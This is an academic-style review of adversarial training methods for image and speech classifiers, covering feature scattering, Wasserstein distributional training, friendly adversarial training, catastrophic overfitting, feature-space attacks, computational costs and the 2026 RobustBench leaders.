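Bouniot and colleagues also tested Prototype Conformity, a defence that pulls examples of the same class tightly together and pushes different classes apart. Its published network had 32.3% accuracy under their PGD attack but only 0.3% under AutoAttack. Separating the classes evidently does not guarantee robustness, since an attack may still move an image from one cluster to another.

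### Sharing one budget among many images

Adversarial training usually sets the same perturbation limit for every image. Distributionally robust training instead limits how far the whole set of images moves, as measured by a Wasserstein (optimal transport) distance. An attacker could then perturb images only slightly if their classification is hard to change, and perturb those close to a decision boundary more.

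Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, replace the hard limit with a price λ per unit of distance. With g for the loss and c for the cost of moving an image, they solve

min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of λε + the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of g(x′, x, y) − λ · c(x′, x) ].

For a given λ, the search still handles each image separately. The images affect one another only through λ, which rises when the average cost in a batch exceeds ε and falls when the average is below ε. The cost grows steeply once an image leaves its usual cube, so the attack pulls the image back gradually instead of clipping it at the edge.

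The gains under AutoAttack were small but consistent. For a ResNet-18 tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the method raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.8% with PGD training and from 49.1% to 49.9% with TRADES. For a wide network tested on the full test set, it added 0.9 points to PGD training's 52.1% and 0.6 points to TRADES's 53.8%. It also added half a point to adversarial weight perturbation, a stronger method that disturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

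Part of the gain could come from larger perturbations, because 78% of the pixel changes exceeded the limit by the end of training. Bui and colleagues tested this by running ordinary PGD training with a budget of 0.034, the average of the largest changes their method made. Accuracy against PGD attacks rose only from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 48.9% for their method, so a larger budget for every image does not explain the result.

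It is less certain that sharing the budget explains the added robustness. No pixel exceeded the limit by more than a tenth, which is less than one brightness level, so little of the budget could pass from one image to another. In a two-dimensional example, the method behaved as intended, with points near the boundary moving beyond the usual limit and distant ones staying close to their starting positions. But λ also fell to zero there whatever its initial value, and when λ is zero the points no longer influence one another. The softer limit may matter more than the sharing. Fixing λ at a typical value and changing nothing else would separate the two effects. An older method with a fixed λ performed poorly in Bui and colleagues' tests, but it also used a different cost function.

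Bai, He and colleagues (2025) redistribute perturbation more strongly in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They limit the average squared perturbation and make each image's share proportional to the steepness of its loss. If one of two images has a loss three times as steep as the other's and the budget is 8 brightness levels, the first step of the attack would point towards a change of 3.6 levels for the flatter image and 10.7 for the steeper one. Images the network already misclassifies get no perturbation, because the attack's loss is constant for them. The make-up of a batch matters here too, since a batch with steeper losses gets a larger budget.

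Bai and colleagues used this attack to fine-tune networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs. They report that this improved accuracy when the attacker may share the budget and maintained accuracy under the usual budget, where they claim no gain. The improvement was smaller for networks already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. They measured both kinds of accuracy with 20-step attacks related to PGD.

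### When separate searches waste effort

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves that searching separately for each example's attack can move the examples farther than necessary when the attacker's objective penalizes distance. Suppose two training points lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and gradient ascent takes them to (3, 1) and (3, 0). The squared distances total 20. If the points exchanged destinations, the total loss would be the same but the squared distances would total only 18. In an optimal attack, no such exchange can reduce the total squared distance, a property known as cyclical monotonicity. The paper shows that gradient ascent with small enough steps has this property in one dimension but can lose it in two.

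Their remedy, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between moving all the points uphill and reassigning their destinations to minimize the total cost. A second method builds the property into a neural network that computes the perturbations. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and robot-style control tasks, the network-based method was the most robust overall, while reassignment was only competitive with existing distributionally robust methods.

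The argument has limited relevance to the other attacks in this field. In classification, the loss depends on the label as well as the image, so exchanging destinations leaves the total loss unchanged only between images of the same class. A batch with few images per class would allow few such exchanges. Under a hard budget of 8/255, the cubes around two different photographs also almost never overlap, so the images could not exchange destinations. In that case, PGD loses nothing by searching separately for each image, although each search may be imperfect.

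### Feature scattering for speaker recognition

In *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) tested feature scattering on speech instead of images. Their network identifies which of 251 people is speaking in recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The attacks change the sound wave by at most 0.002 at any point, which leaves the speech about 30 decibels louder than the perturbation.

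They trained one network with ten-step PGD, one with ten steps of feature scattering, and one with a hybrid attack that maximises the sum of cross-entropy, the transport distance, and a margin loss based on the CW loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | CW loss, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.3 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Feature scattering | 96.1 | 53.2 | 32.5 |
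| Hybrid | 97.7 | 78.8 | 78.5 |

Feature scattering alone did much worse than PGD training, and its accuracy differed by over 20 points between the two attacks, a far larger gap than on CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues suggest that the transport distance pushes a recording towards some unspecified speaker, but that nothing makes the push effective. As a test attack, ten steps of feature scattering reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0% but left the PGD-trained network at 96.6%, almost its clean accuracy. Ten steps of PGD reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 78.2%.

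The hybrid's lead of about three points over PGD training is more credible, because its scores under the two losses are nearly the same. Pal and colleagues also found that longer attacks changed the results little and that very large budgets reduced accuracy almost to zero. However, they did not run an attack as varied as AutoAttack. The hybrid also trains on clean recordings as well as attacked ones, which may account for some of its lead.

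Used alone in training, the transport distance was the weakest of the hybrid's three parts. Yet the best pair always included it, with cross-entropy under the PGD attack and with the margin loss under the CW attack. It therefore seems useful as an addition to an attack that follows the labels, but not as a replacement. It is doubtful whether the coupling contributes. With 251 equally common speakers, about 60% of the recordings in even a batch of 128 would have no other recording by the same speaker, so the transport plan would probably match most recordings with themselves.

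## Must the attack used in training be as strong as PGD?

Feature scattering barely hurt a PGD-trained speech network when used as a test attack. Whether that counts against training on it depends on what "strong" means. A strong attack can be one that sharply raises the current network's loss, or one that makes networks robust when they are trained on it. We call the first property the attack's damage and the second its training value.

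The min-max formulation links an attack's strength to its usefulness for training. If the inner search always found the worst perturbation, training on it would directly lower the worst-case loss. When the search is approximate, this link is weaker, and a stronger attack can be less useful for training.

### Feature distance is not damage

An attack that maximises feature distance does not directly maximise the classification loss. For example, if an image has logits of 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, and the transport plan matches the image with itself, feature scattering maximises the cosine distance from the clean logits. The table compares two changes that each move the second logit by 2.

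| Logits | Cosine distance from clean | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 (clean) | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3, −1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Lowering the second logit makes the network more confident in the right answer, while raising it produces a tie between two classes. Feature scattering would still choose the first, harmless change because it covers almost twice the distance.

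The size of the perturbation matters less. In the algorithm of Zhang and Wang, the random start and single clipped step take half the pixels to the full ε. The others end anywhere between 0 and ε, or at ε/2 on average. The mean change is therefore

½ · ε + ½ · ε/2 = 0.75ε,

the figure given earlier. The calculation treats the step's direction as independent of the starting noise. That is nearly true, because a gradient that comes from ten logits can line up only slightly with random noise in 3,072 dimensions.

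FGSM with the same random start also changes pixels by 0.75ε on average. If the loss were linear, this attack would achieve three-quarters of the greatest possible increase. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tests a version with a step of 1.25ε, which by the same calculation changes pixels by 0.86ε on average. Feature scattering differs from these attacks mainly in its direction.

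### Stopping PGD at the first error

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that PGD can be too strong for training. If the search continues after the network misclassifies an image, it may move the image far into another class's region. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. Clean images from the two classes formed separate groups. Twenty-step PGD mixed the groups heavily, while a search that stopped at the first error mixed them much less.

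Friendly adversarial training runs PGD but checks the network's prediction at every step. It stops τ steps after the first misclassification, where τ is small, for example 0 to 3. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs for the full number of steps. Among the perturbations that cause a confident error, the method thus looks for one with a low loss instead of the highest.

The theoretical argument for a weaker attack is that robust accuracy depends on how many images are misclassified, not on how high their loss is. If the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified image, the total loss is an upper bound on the number of errors, and raising it further only loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. A tighter bound does not guarantee that training will find better weights, so the case for a weaker attack depends on experimental results.

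Friendly training mainly improved clean accuracy. On a wide CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, it reached 89.3% on clean images, against 87.3% for PGD training. Friendly training scored 46.1% under 20-step PGD and PGD training scored 45.8%, while both scored 46.8% under an attack on the CW loss. Applied to TRADES, friendly training raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% and left accuracy under the CW attack almost unchanged, at 54.3% against 54.5%.

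The gentler search also allows larger training budgets. Standard PGD training of a ResNet-18 failed at budgets above about 15/255. The wide network, trained with friendly training at 16/255 and tested at 8/255, reached 49.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 48.7% under the CW attack. That gain reflects both the larger budget and the gentler search, and it did not appear with TRADES under the CW attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack.

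A friendly attack with τ = 0 is weaker than full PGD, but it succeeds on every image that full PGD would from the same starting point, because it stops early only once the model misclassifies the image. Guided interpolation uses the same kind of prediction check to find attackable images. Feature scattering doesn't check predictions, so its lower loss may mean that it fooled the model on fewer images.

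### Measuring how far the search has got

As a network becomes more robust, friendly training needs more steps to fool it, so the search lengthens by itself. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, had earlier controlled this progression with an explicit measure. For a perturbation δ and the loss gradient g at the perturbed image, they compute

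c = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g.

This is the largest further increase in loss within the budget, as predicted by a linear approximation. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel is already at its limit in the gradient's direction.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with L(δ) = 2δ − 3δ² and ε = 1, c is 2 at the clean input, 0.375 after one PGD step to δ = 0.25, and 0 at the peak, δ = 1/3. At δ = 1, where FGSM lands, c is 8 because the slope is −4 and the allowed range extends 2 units in the uphill direction.

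A low c means that the search has little left to gain by following the gradient, but the perturbation it has found may still be harmless. If a network masks its gradients by making the loss flat, c is close to zero whether or not the perturbation does damage.

For networks trained with PGD, c was a better indicator of robustness than the loss. Wang and colleagues trained eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD, using step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. The losses on the final epoch's training examples had almost the same distribution for all step sizes, but c was more concentrated near zero for the more robust networks. Each network had adapted to its own training attack, so the loss that the attack reached was a poor measure of how useful the attack was for training.

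They also found that c was lowest early in training, when near-maximal perturbations are easy to find. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved the final robustness. It also raised the share of examples with c below 0.1 at the end of training, from under 30% to over 35%. Their full method stops PGD on each image once c falls below a threshold, which declines from 0.5 to 0 by epoch 100.

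On a wide network, this raised accuracy from 45.8% to 48.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 46.8% to 47.3% under the CW attack. Clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%. An older curriculum that only increases the number of PGD steps did worse under the CW attack, at 42.3%. Weak early attacks can help, but much of the reported benefit depends on the loss used by the test attack.

The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues does not explain the benefit either, because its error term grows with c, which would favour a thorough search from the start. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues offer a more direct explanation in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020). They followed the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10 and found that a budget of 8/255 produced small weight gradients and kept the network near its poor starting point. With smaller budgets, the weights moved faster and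 the error fell sooner. They also prove that, with a large enough budget, no linear classifier beats one that gives every input the same answer. They recommend starting with a small budget and then varying it periodically. Their experiments vary the budget, not the number of attack steps, but both determine how hard the early examples are.

### How a weak attack loses its effect

Catastrophic overfitting is the main evidence against weak attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights throughout FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to examine it almost batch by batch. Robustness collapsed in epochs 19 to 21 in all three runs. In one run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

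Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0. Before the collapse, a single step pointed in roughly the same direction as several steps. Afterwards, FGSM no longer made the images harder to classify, so the network was effectively training on clean images, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy. Accuracy under three-step PGD also rose, to 86%, so even a short iterative attack can miss the failure. More detailed tracking showed that the similarity began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did.

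Pan explains that training does not recover because the training loss barely changes. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the FGSM examples along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The optimiser therefore had almost no gradient leading back to the robust weights.

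Other accounts describe what the network has learned by then. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognise in place of the image. This resembles label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's measurements.

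### When one step is enough

One-step training can avoid the collapse if its steps remain useful. Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size to the curvature of the loss by comparing the gradient before the step with the gradient at the attacked image. This needs almost no extra computation because training already backpropagates through that image. In the one-dimensional example, a trial step of 0.1 reduces the slope from 2 to 1.4, so the share of the original slope that remains is v = 0.7. Dividing the step by 1 − v gives 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, exactly the position of the peak.

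SORA sets the maximum step to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and that maximum. The v used for each batch is an average over past batches. On CIFAR-10, the maximum step stayed at its cap for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training reached 0.4%, and N-FGSM, which uses larger random noise and omits the clipping, reached 1.9%. When SORA's steps did not depend on curvature, its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

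N-FGSM works much better on the standard datasets, where some one-step methods match PGD training. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, that Pan reports for ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Training | Steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| FGSM with random start | One | 43.09 | 21.42 |
| N-FGSM | One | 47.77 | 24.86 |
| GradAlign | One | 47.99 | 25.37 |
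| Pan's method | One | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| PGD | Several | 44.33 | 21.44 |
| PGD with averaged weights | Several | 50.49 | 26.90 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, which usually comes from before a collapse. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, penalises misalignment between gradients at different points in the cube of allowed perturbations around an image.

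Pan's method penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. One penalty compares each image with its attacked version. Another takes relations among examples into account by treating the differences for a whole batch as a matrix and penalising the sum of its singular values. This second penalty needs careful tuning. At the strength used for CIFAR-10, it reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 11.2%.

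The method also resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls by more than 8 points. In one CIFAR-10 run, the network recovered after such a reset and finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later and the network finished at 7.9%. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the 8-point threshold collapsed, though Pan calculates that so few runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. Training with a one-step attack can therefore work as well as training with a multi-step attack, at least on this network, but Pan's version still needs a stronger attack to detect collapse.

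### Feature losses as test attacks

Feature-space losses can be strong at test time when the labels guide them. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT* (2021), attack pixels using a loss that comes partly from a hidden layer:

1. Freeze the network and attach a small classifier to each residual block, a group of layers. The classifier averages each channel over the image and applies one layer of weights. Train these classifiers on the training images.
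2. Choose one block, usually the second-last, and blend its classifier's logits with the network's own.
3. Follow the gradient of cross-entropy on the blended logits, with steps that shrink steadily from 2ε towards 0.
4. Repeat with different blending weights and, in the full version, with each wrong class as a target.

Before blending, the attack divides each set of logits by the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one. Like the DLR loss, this removes the effect of scale, so high confidence does not make the gradient vanish. Once the attack fools the hidden classifier, it drops that classifier's part of the loss and uses only the part from the network's output.

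Yu and colleagues noticed that fooling a classifier attached to a hidden layer often fools the whole network, even when the network resists PGD on its output. This happens because changes to the features at one layer carry into later layers. An attack that uses a loss on hidden features can therefore succeed when the output loss gives poor directions.

The full attack reduced accuracy slightly below AutoAttack's already much lower figures, from 36.6% to 35.9% for feature scattering and from 36.5% to 35.1% for adversarial interpolation. For TRADES, accuracy fell only from 53.1% to 52.9%. The most thorough version needs up to 100,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. A version limited to 6,000 passes did nearly as well, reducing accuracy to 36.0% for feature scattering and 35.2% for adversarial interpolation.

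On a PGD-trained network, most of LAFEAT's advantage over plain PGD comes from improvements other than the hidden loss. In a separate test on such a network, accuracy was 47.1% under 100-step PGD, 41.2% under LAFEAT without the hidden loss, and 41.1% under LAFEAT with it. Across 14 published defences, adding the hidden loss had a larger average effect than the other improvements, but that average includes several defences that fail almost completely under strong attacks.

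Yu and colleagues trained a second network with PGD on both its output and its hidden classifiers. Clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.5%, but accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.1% to 41.3%. They take this as a sign that more robust hidden features improve overall robustness, but a difference of 0.2 points between two networks is weak evidence.

Other feature-space attacks serve different purposes. Kumari and colleagues trained networks on latent perturbations, and also used these perturbations to build a test attack, which they found about as effective as PGD. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks that alter an image's code inside a generative network, and others that move an image's features towards those of a target class so that the attack transfers better to other networks. The second kind resembles the inner step of adversarial interpolation, but is designed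 for transfer instead of training.

### What a training attack has to achieve

The evidence favours judging a training attack by whether it keeps finding the current network's errors, rather than by how much it raises the loss. Friendly adversarial training stops short of maximising the loss once it finds an error, yet the trained network remains robust. One-step training works while the direction of its step agrees reasonably well with PGD's, and fails when the network changes so that the step no longer produces an effective attack.

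This also suggests that feature scattering falls short because its objective has no direct connection to errors. As the network changes, the perturbations can keep moving the features a long way while fooling the network on fewer and fewer images, and nothing in the search corrects for this. The method's single step and average change of 0.75ε are not enough to explain the result, since other one-step methods reach 48% to 50% under AutoAttack on a smaller network, though with different training settings.

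A direct test would run feature scattering and a much stronger attack on the same weights throughout training, and count the images on which each one fools the network. A targeted attack on the gap between logits would be a safer choice for the stronger attack. PGD on cross-entropy would not work, because it badly overestimates the robustness of these networks. Pan saw a similar problem in one collapsed network, which kept a high validation score under 10-step PGD after it had lost its robustness on test images.

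## What do the methods cost, and what do the most robust classifiers use now?

Feature scattering takes about a third as many passes through the network per batch as training with seven-step PGD. But Zhang and Wang ran it for twice as many epochs, so it saves less computation over a whole run, and other methods that need little computation have produced more robust networks. The most robust recent classifiers come from much larger training runs, with millions of artificial images.

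### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training uses one of each per batch, and every PGD step adds one of each, so seven-step PGD training needs eight forward and eight backward passes per batch. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), training a 101-layer network on ImageNet with 30 PGD steps took about 38 hours on 128 graphics processors. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10, a far smaller dataset, took about four days on one processor.

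Feature scattering needs five passes per batch. One forward pass computes the features of the clean images, a forward and a backward pass produce the attack, and another forward and backward pass update the weights. Adversarial interpolation also needs five, because each image's partner comes from the same batch and one forward pass over the clean batch gives all the partners' features.

The last column below multiplies the passes by the number of epochs that Zhang and Wang used for each method.

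| Training | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch | Epochs | Passes × epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 8 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Feature scattering | 3 | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 3 | 2 | – | – |

Feature scattering takes 31% as much computation as PGD training per batch, but 63% as much per run. Adversarial interpolation would take about as much as feature scattering over the same number of epochs.

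These figures assume that both methods use the same network and that forward and backward passes take equal time. A full backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. Counting it double lowers the estimate of feature scattering's time to 58% of PGD's. A careful program would skip the weight gradients during the attack, which saves PGD more time and raises the estimate to 71%.

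The released code runs more passes than the table counts. The feature scattering routine in *attack_methods.py* runs the clean batch through the network three times and uses only the third result for the attack. The PGD routine in the same file runs the clean batch twice and uses neither result in its search. With these extra passes included, feature scattering takes 7 passes per batch and PGD takes 18, so feature scattering needs 78% as many as PGD over the whole run. The feature scattering routine also leaves the clean features connected to the gradient computation, which causes an unnecessary backward pass unless the transport function disconnects them. All of these extra passes would be easy to remove, so the table gives a fairer comparison of the methods themselves.

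Sinkhorn's algorithm adds very little arithmetic. Each iteration rescales the rows and columns of a 60-by-60 table in roughly 15,000 operations, so 1,000 iterations take about 15 million. Zhang and Wang's network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, needs about 5 billion multiplications per image and over 300 billion for a batch of 60. The iterations could still take noticeable time, because they run one after another and each is too small to use a graphics processor fully. If each took 50 millionths of a second, 1,000 would take a twentieth of a second, which is comparable to a forward pass on hardware of that period.

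A reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper correctly objected that feature scattering needs more computation than PGD training when both take the same number of steps. With seven steps each, feature scattering would need 17 passes and have to solve seven transport problems, while PGD would need 16 passes. Feature scattering uses less computation only because it stops after one step. FGSM with a random start also takes one step, and it needs just four passes because it doesn't use clean features.

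### Free and Fast adversarial training

Free adversarial training uses the backward pass that ordinary training already makes to update the weights. In the same pass, it also computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and uses it to update the perturbation. This gives only one attack step per pass, so *Adversarial Training for Free!* trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs in which every batch appears eight times. The total for this run is 400 in the units of the table above.

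One drawback is that the weights change between attack steps, so each pixel gradient comes from a slightly older version of the network. Another is that the network trains on the same few images several times before moving on to others.

Fast adversarial training, from *Fast is better than free* (2020), takes one FGSM step from a random start. It can suffer catastrophic overfitting, but it spends nothing on a clean pass or a transport plan. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, allows a comparison of all these methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

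| Training | Passes per weight update | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast | 4 | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Feature scattering | 5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.98% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.25% | 36.45% |
| PGD | 16 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |

Fast training scores 6.6 points higher than feature scattering, even though a pass through its network takes only about a tenth as much computation. Free training scores 4.8 points higher than feature scattering. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), which runs most attack steps through the first layer alone, reached 44.83%, slightly above the PGD-trained network in the table.

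Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are less robust than the other three methods, but their accuracy on clean images is 3 to 7 points higher. That was a real advantage in 2019. By 2022, however, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without added images had reached 88.71% on clean images and 57.81% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is little more than a point below that of feature scattering, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 21 points higher.

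### The leaders in April 2026

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained with 300 million synthetic images, made by an image generator to supplement the 50,000 real training images.

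The third-placed network, a much narrower WideResNet-82-8, comes from the same study and was trained with the same number of synthetic images. It scores 71.59%, ahead of the 70.69% that *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) achieved with a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million images. Computation in these networks grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so the WideResNet-82-8 needs about 30% as much per image as the WideResNet-70-16. The leading WideResNet-94-16 scores 2.1 points higher than the WideResNet-82-8 but needs more than four times as much computation per pass.

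MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top-ranked network after training, ranked second. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but a version of Auto-PGD adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks by the lowest known accuracy. AutoAttack can therefore still overestimate robustness, though by far less than PGD did for feature scattering.

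*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a vision transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is higher than the leaderboard's top result of 73.71%, though the network is not listed there. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and relates them to one another using attention, the mechanism behind language models. Earlier vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had lagged behind WideResNets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on small datasets.

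### Where the gains come from

Some RobustBench entries differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what each change contributes:

| Main difference | Lower entry | Higher entry | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | WideResNet-70-16, no added images: 57.14% | Same architecture, 50 million synthetic images: 70.69% | 13.6 points |
| Network size | ResNet-18, 100 million synthetic images: 58.50% | WideResNet-70-16, same number: 66.10% | 7.6 points |
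| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images: 70.69% | Modified version, same number: 71.07% | 0.4 points |
| Loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images: 67.31% | Same, with a revised loss: 67.73% | 0.4 points |
| Attack | WideResNet-70-16, no added images: 57.14% | Same, with learned attack settings: 57.61% | 0.5 points |

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. The two entries in the data row are almost three years apart, and better training recipes probably account for part of the gain. The last three differences are small enough to come from variation between runs.

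The quality of the image generator matters as well as the number of synthetic images. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% robust accuracy in 2021 with 100 million images from an older generator, and 67.31% in 2023 with 20 million from a better one.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data more cleanly by training the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of synthetic images, keeping the attack unchanged. Under a 40-step PGD attack, accuracy was 56.9% with real images only and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Training on synthetic images alone gave 73.6% under attack, so including real images made almost no difference to that accuracy.

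With this data, larger models and longer training raised scores further. Their smaller model scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Their transformer trained very poorly with the one WideResNets normally use, but the new optimiser added only 0.1 points to a WideResNet, so this change alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

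Methods that change the inner search appear further down the leaderboard, some well above feature scattering. Kumari and colleagues' latent training, which fine-tunes a PGD-trained network on attacks against both pixels and a hidden layer, scores 49.12%. That is 5 points above the original PGD network of Mądry and colleagues, so part of its reported gain held up under AutoAttack. But a ResNet-50 from a software library, trained with ordinary adversarial training, scores 49.25%, so there is little reason to credit the hidden-layer attack with much of the gain. Friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the first error, scores 53.51%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture.

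### The inner attack behind the record

Wu and colleagues train with ten-step TRADES. They closely follow the set-up of *Better Diffusion Models*, which also uses TRADES, and take their synthetic images from it. TRADES does not attack the loss on the true label. Its inner search looks for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, so like feature scattering it is an attack without labels. With p(x) for the predicted probabilities, training seeks

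min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

KL( p ‖ q ) = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ).

The weight β decides how much a stable prediction matters relative to a correct one. Wu and colleagues use β = 3 on CIFAR-10.

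The earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0 shows how this differs from the cosine distance.

| New logits | Cosine distance from clean | KL divergence from clean | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Cosine distance is larger for the harmless first change, but KL divergence is larger for the one that produces a tie. KL divergence compares probabilities, so a shift in the logits matters only to the extent that it changes those probabilities. The divergence grows very large when an attack removes most of the probability from the class the network originally predicted. If the network already misclassifies an image, the same search may move the prediction towards the correct class, but the loss on clean images still uses the true label and corrects such errors.

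TRADES also differs from feature scattering in that its search maximises the same divergence that the weight update then reduces, which keeps the min-max structure for that term. Its search takes ten steps instead of one. In both methods, a step near the clean image enlarges the parts of the perturbation that affect the output most. Repeating this gradually removes the influence of the random start, so TRADES retains less of the initial noise than feature scattering.

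TRADES succeeds with an attack that also ignores the labels, so this alone probably doesn't explain why feature scattering fails. Heavy label smoothing is not always harmful either. Wu and colleagues use a smoothing of 0.4, close to the 0.5 of feature scattering. When they trained with a ten-step attack and plenty of data, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.5% to 71.0%, about the same as a smoothing of 0.1 did.

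### What a large run costs

Ten-step TRADES needs about 25 passes per batch: one for the clean prediction, twenty for the attack, and four to update the weights on both clean and attacked images. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, as on CIFAR-10 itself, Wu and colleagues' longest run of 10,000 epochs comes to 250,000 in the units of the first table. Feature scattering took 1,000, with a much smaller network. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. At that speed, 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours on the whole cluster.

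On RobustBench, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation rank 88th and 89th among 98 defended networks. Each appears only as its original 2019 network, trained without added images, and none of the leading entries is described as using either method. The 37-point gap between feature scattering and the leader therefore reflects differences in data and network size as well as in the attack. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, feature scattering trails the original PGD network by 7 points and the best WideResNets by about 21.

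A fairer test would train a WideResNet-28-10 with feature scattering on the 20 million synthetic images that gave 67.31% with TRADES. With five passes per batch instead of 25, it would take a fifth of the compute for the same number of epochs. It should also include FGSM with a random start, which takes even less compute and, without the extra data, gave a more robust classifier than feature scattering did.
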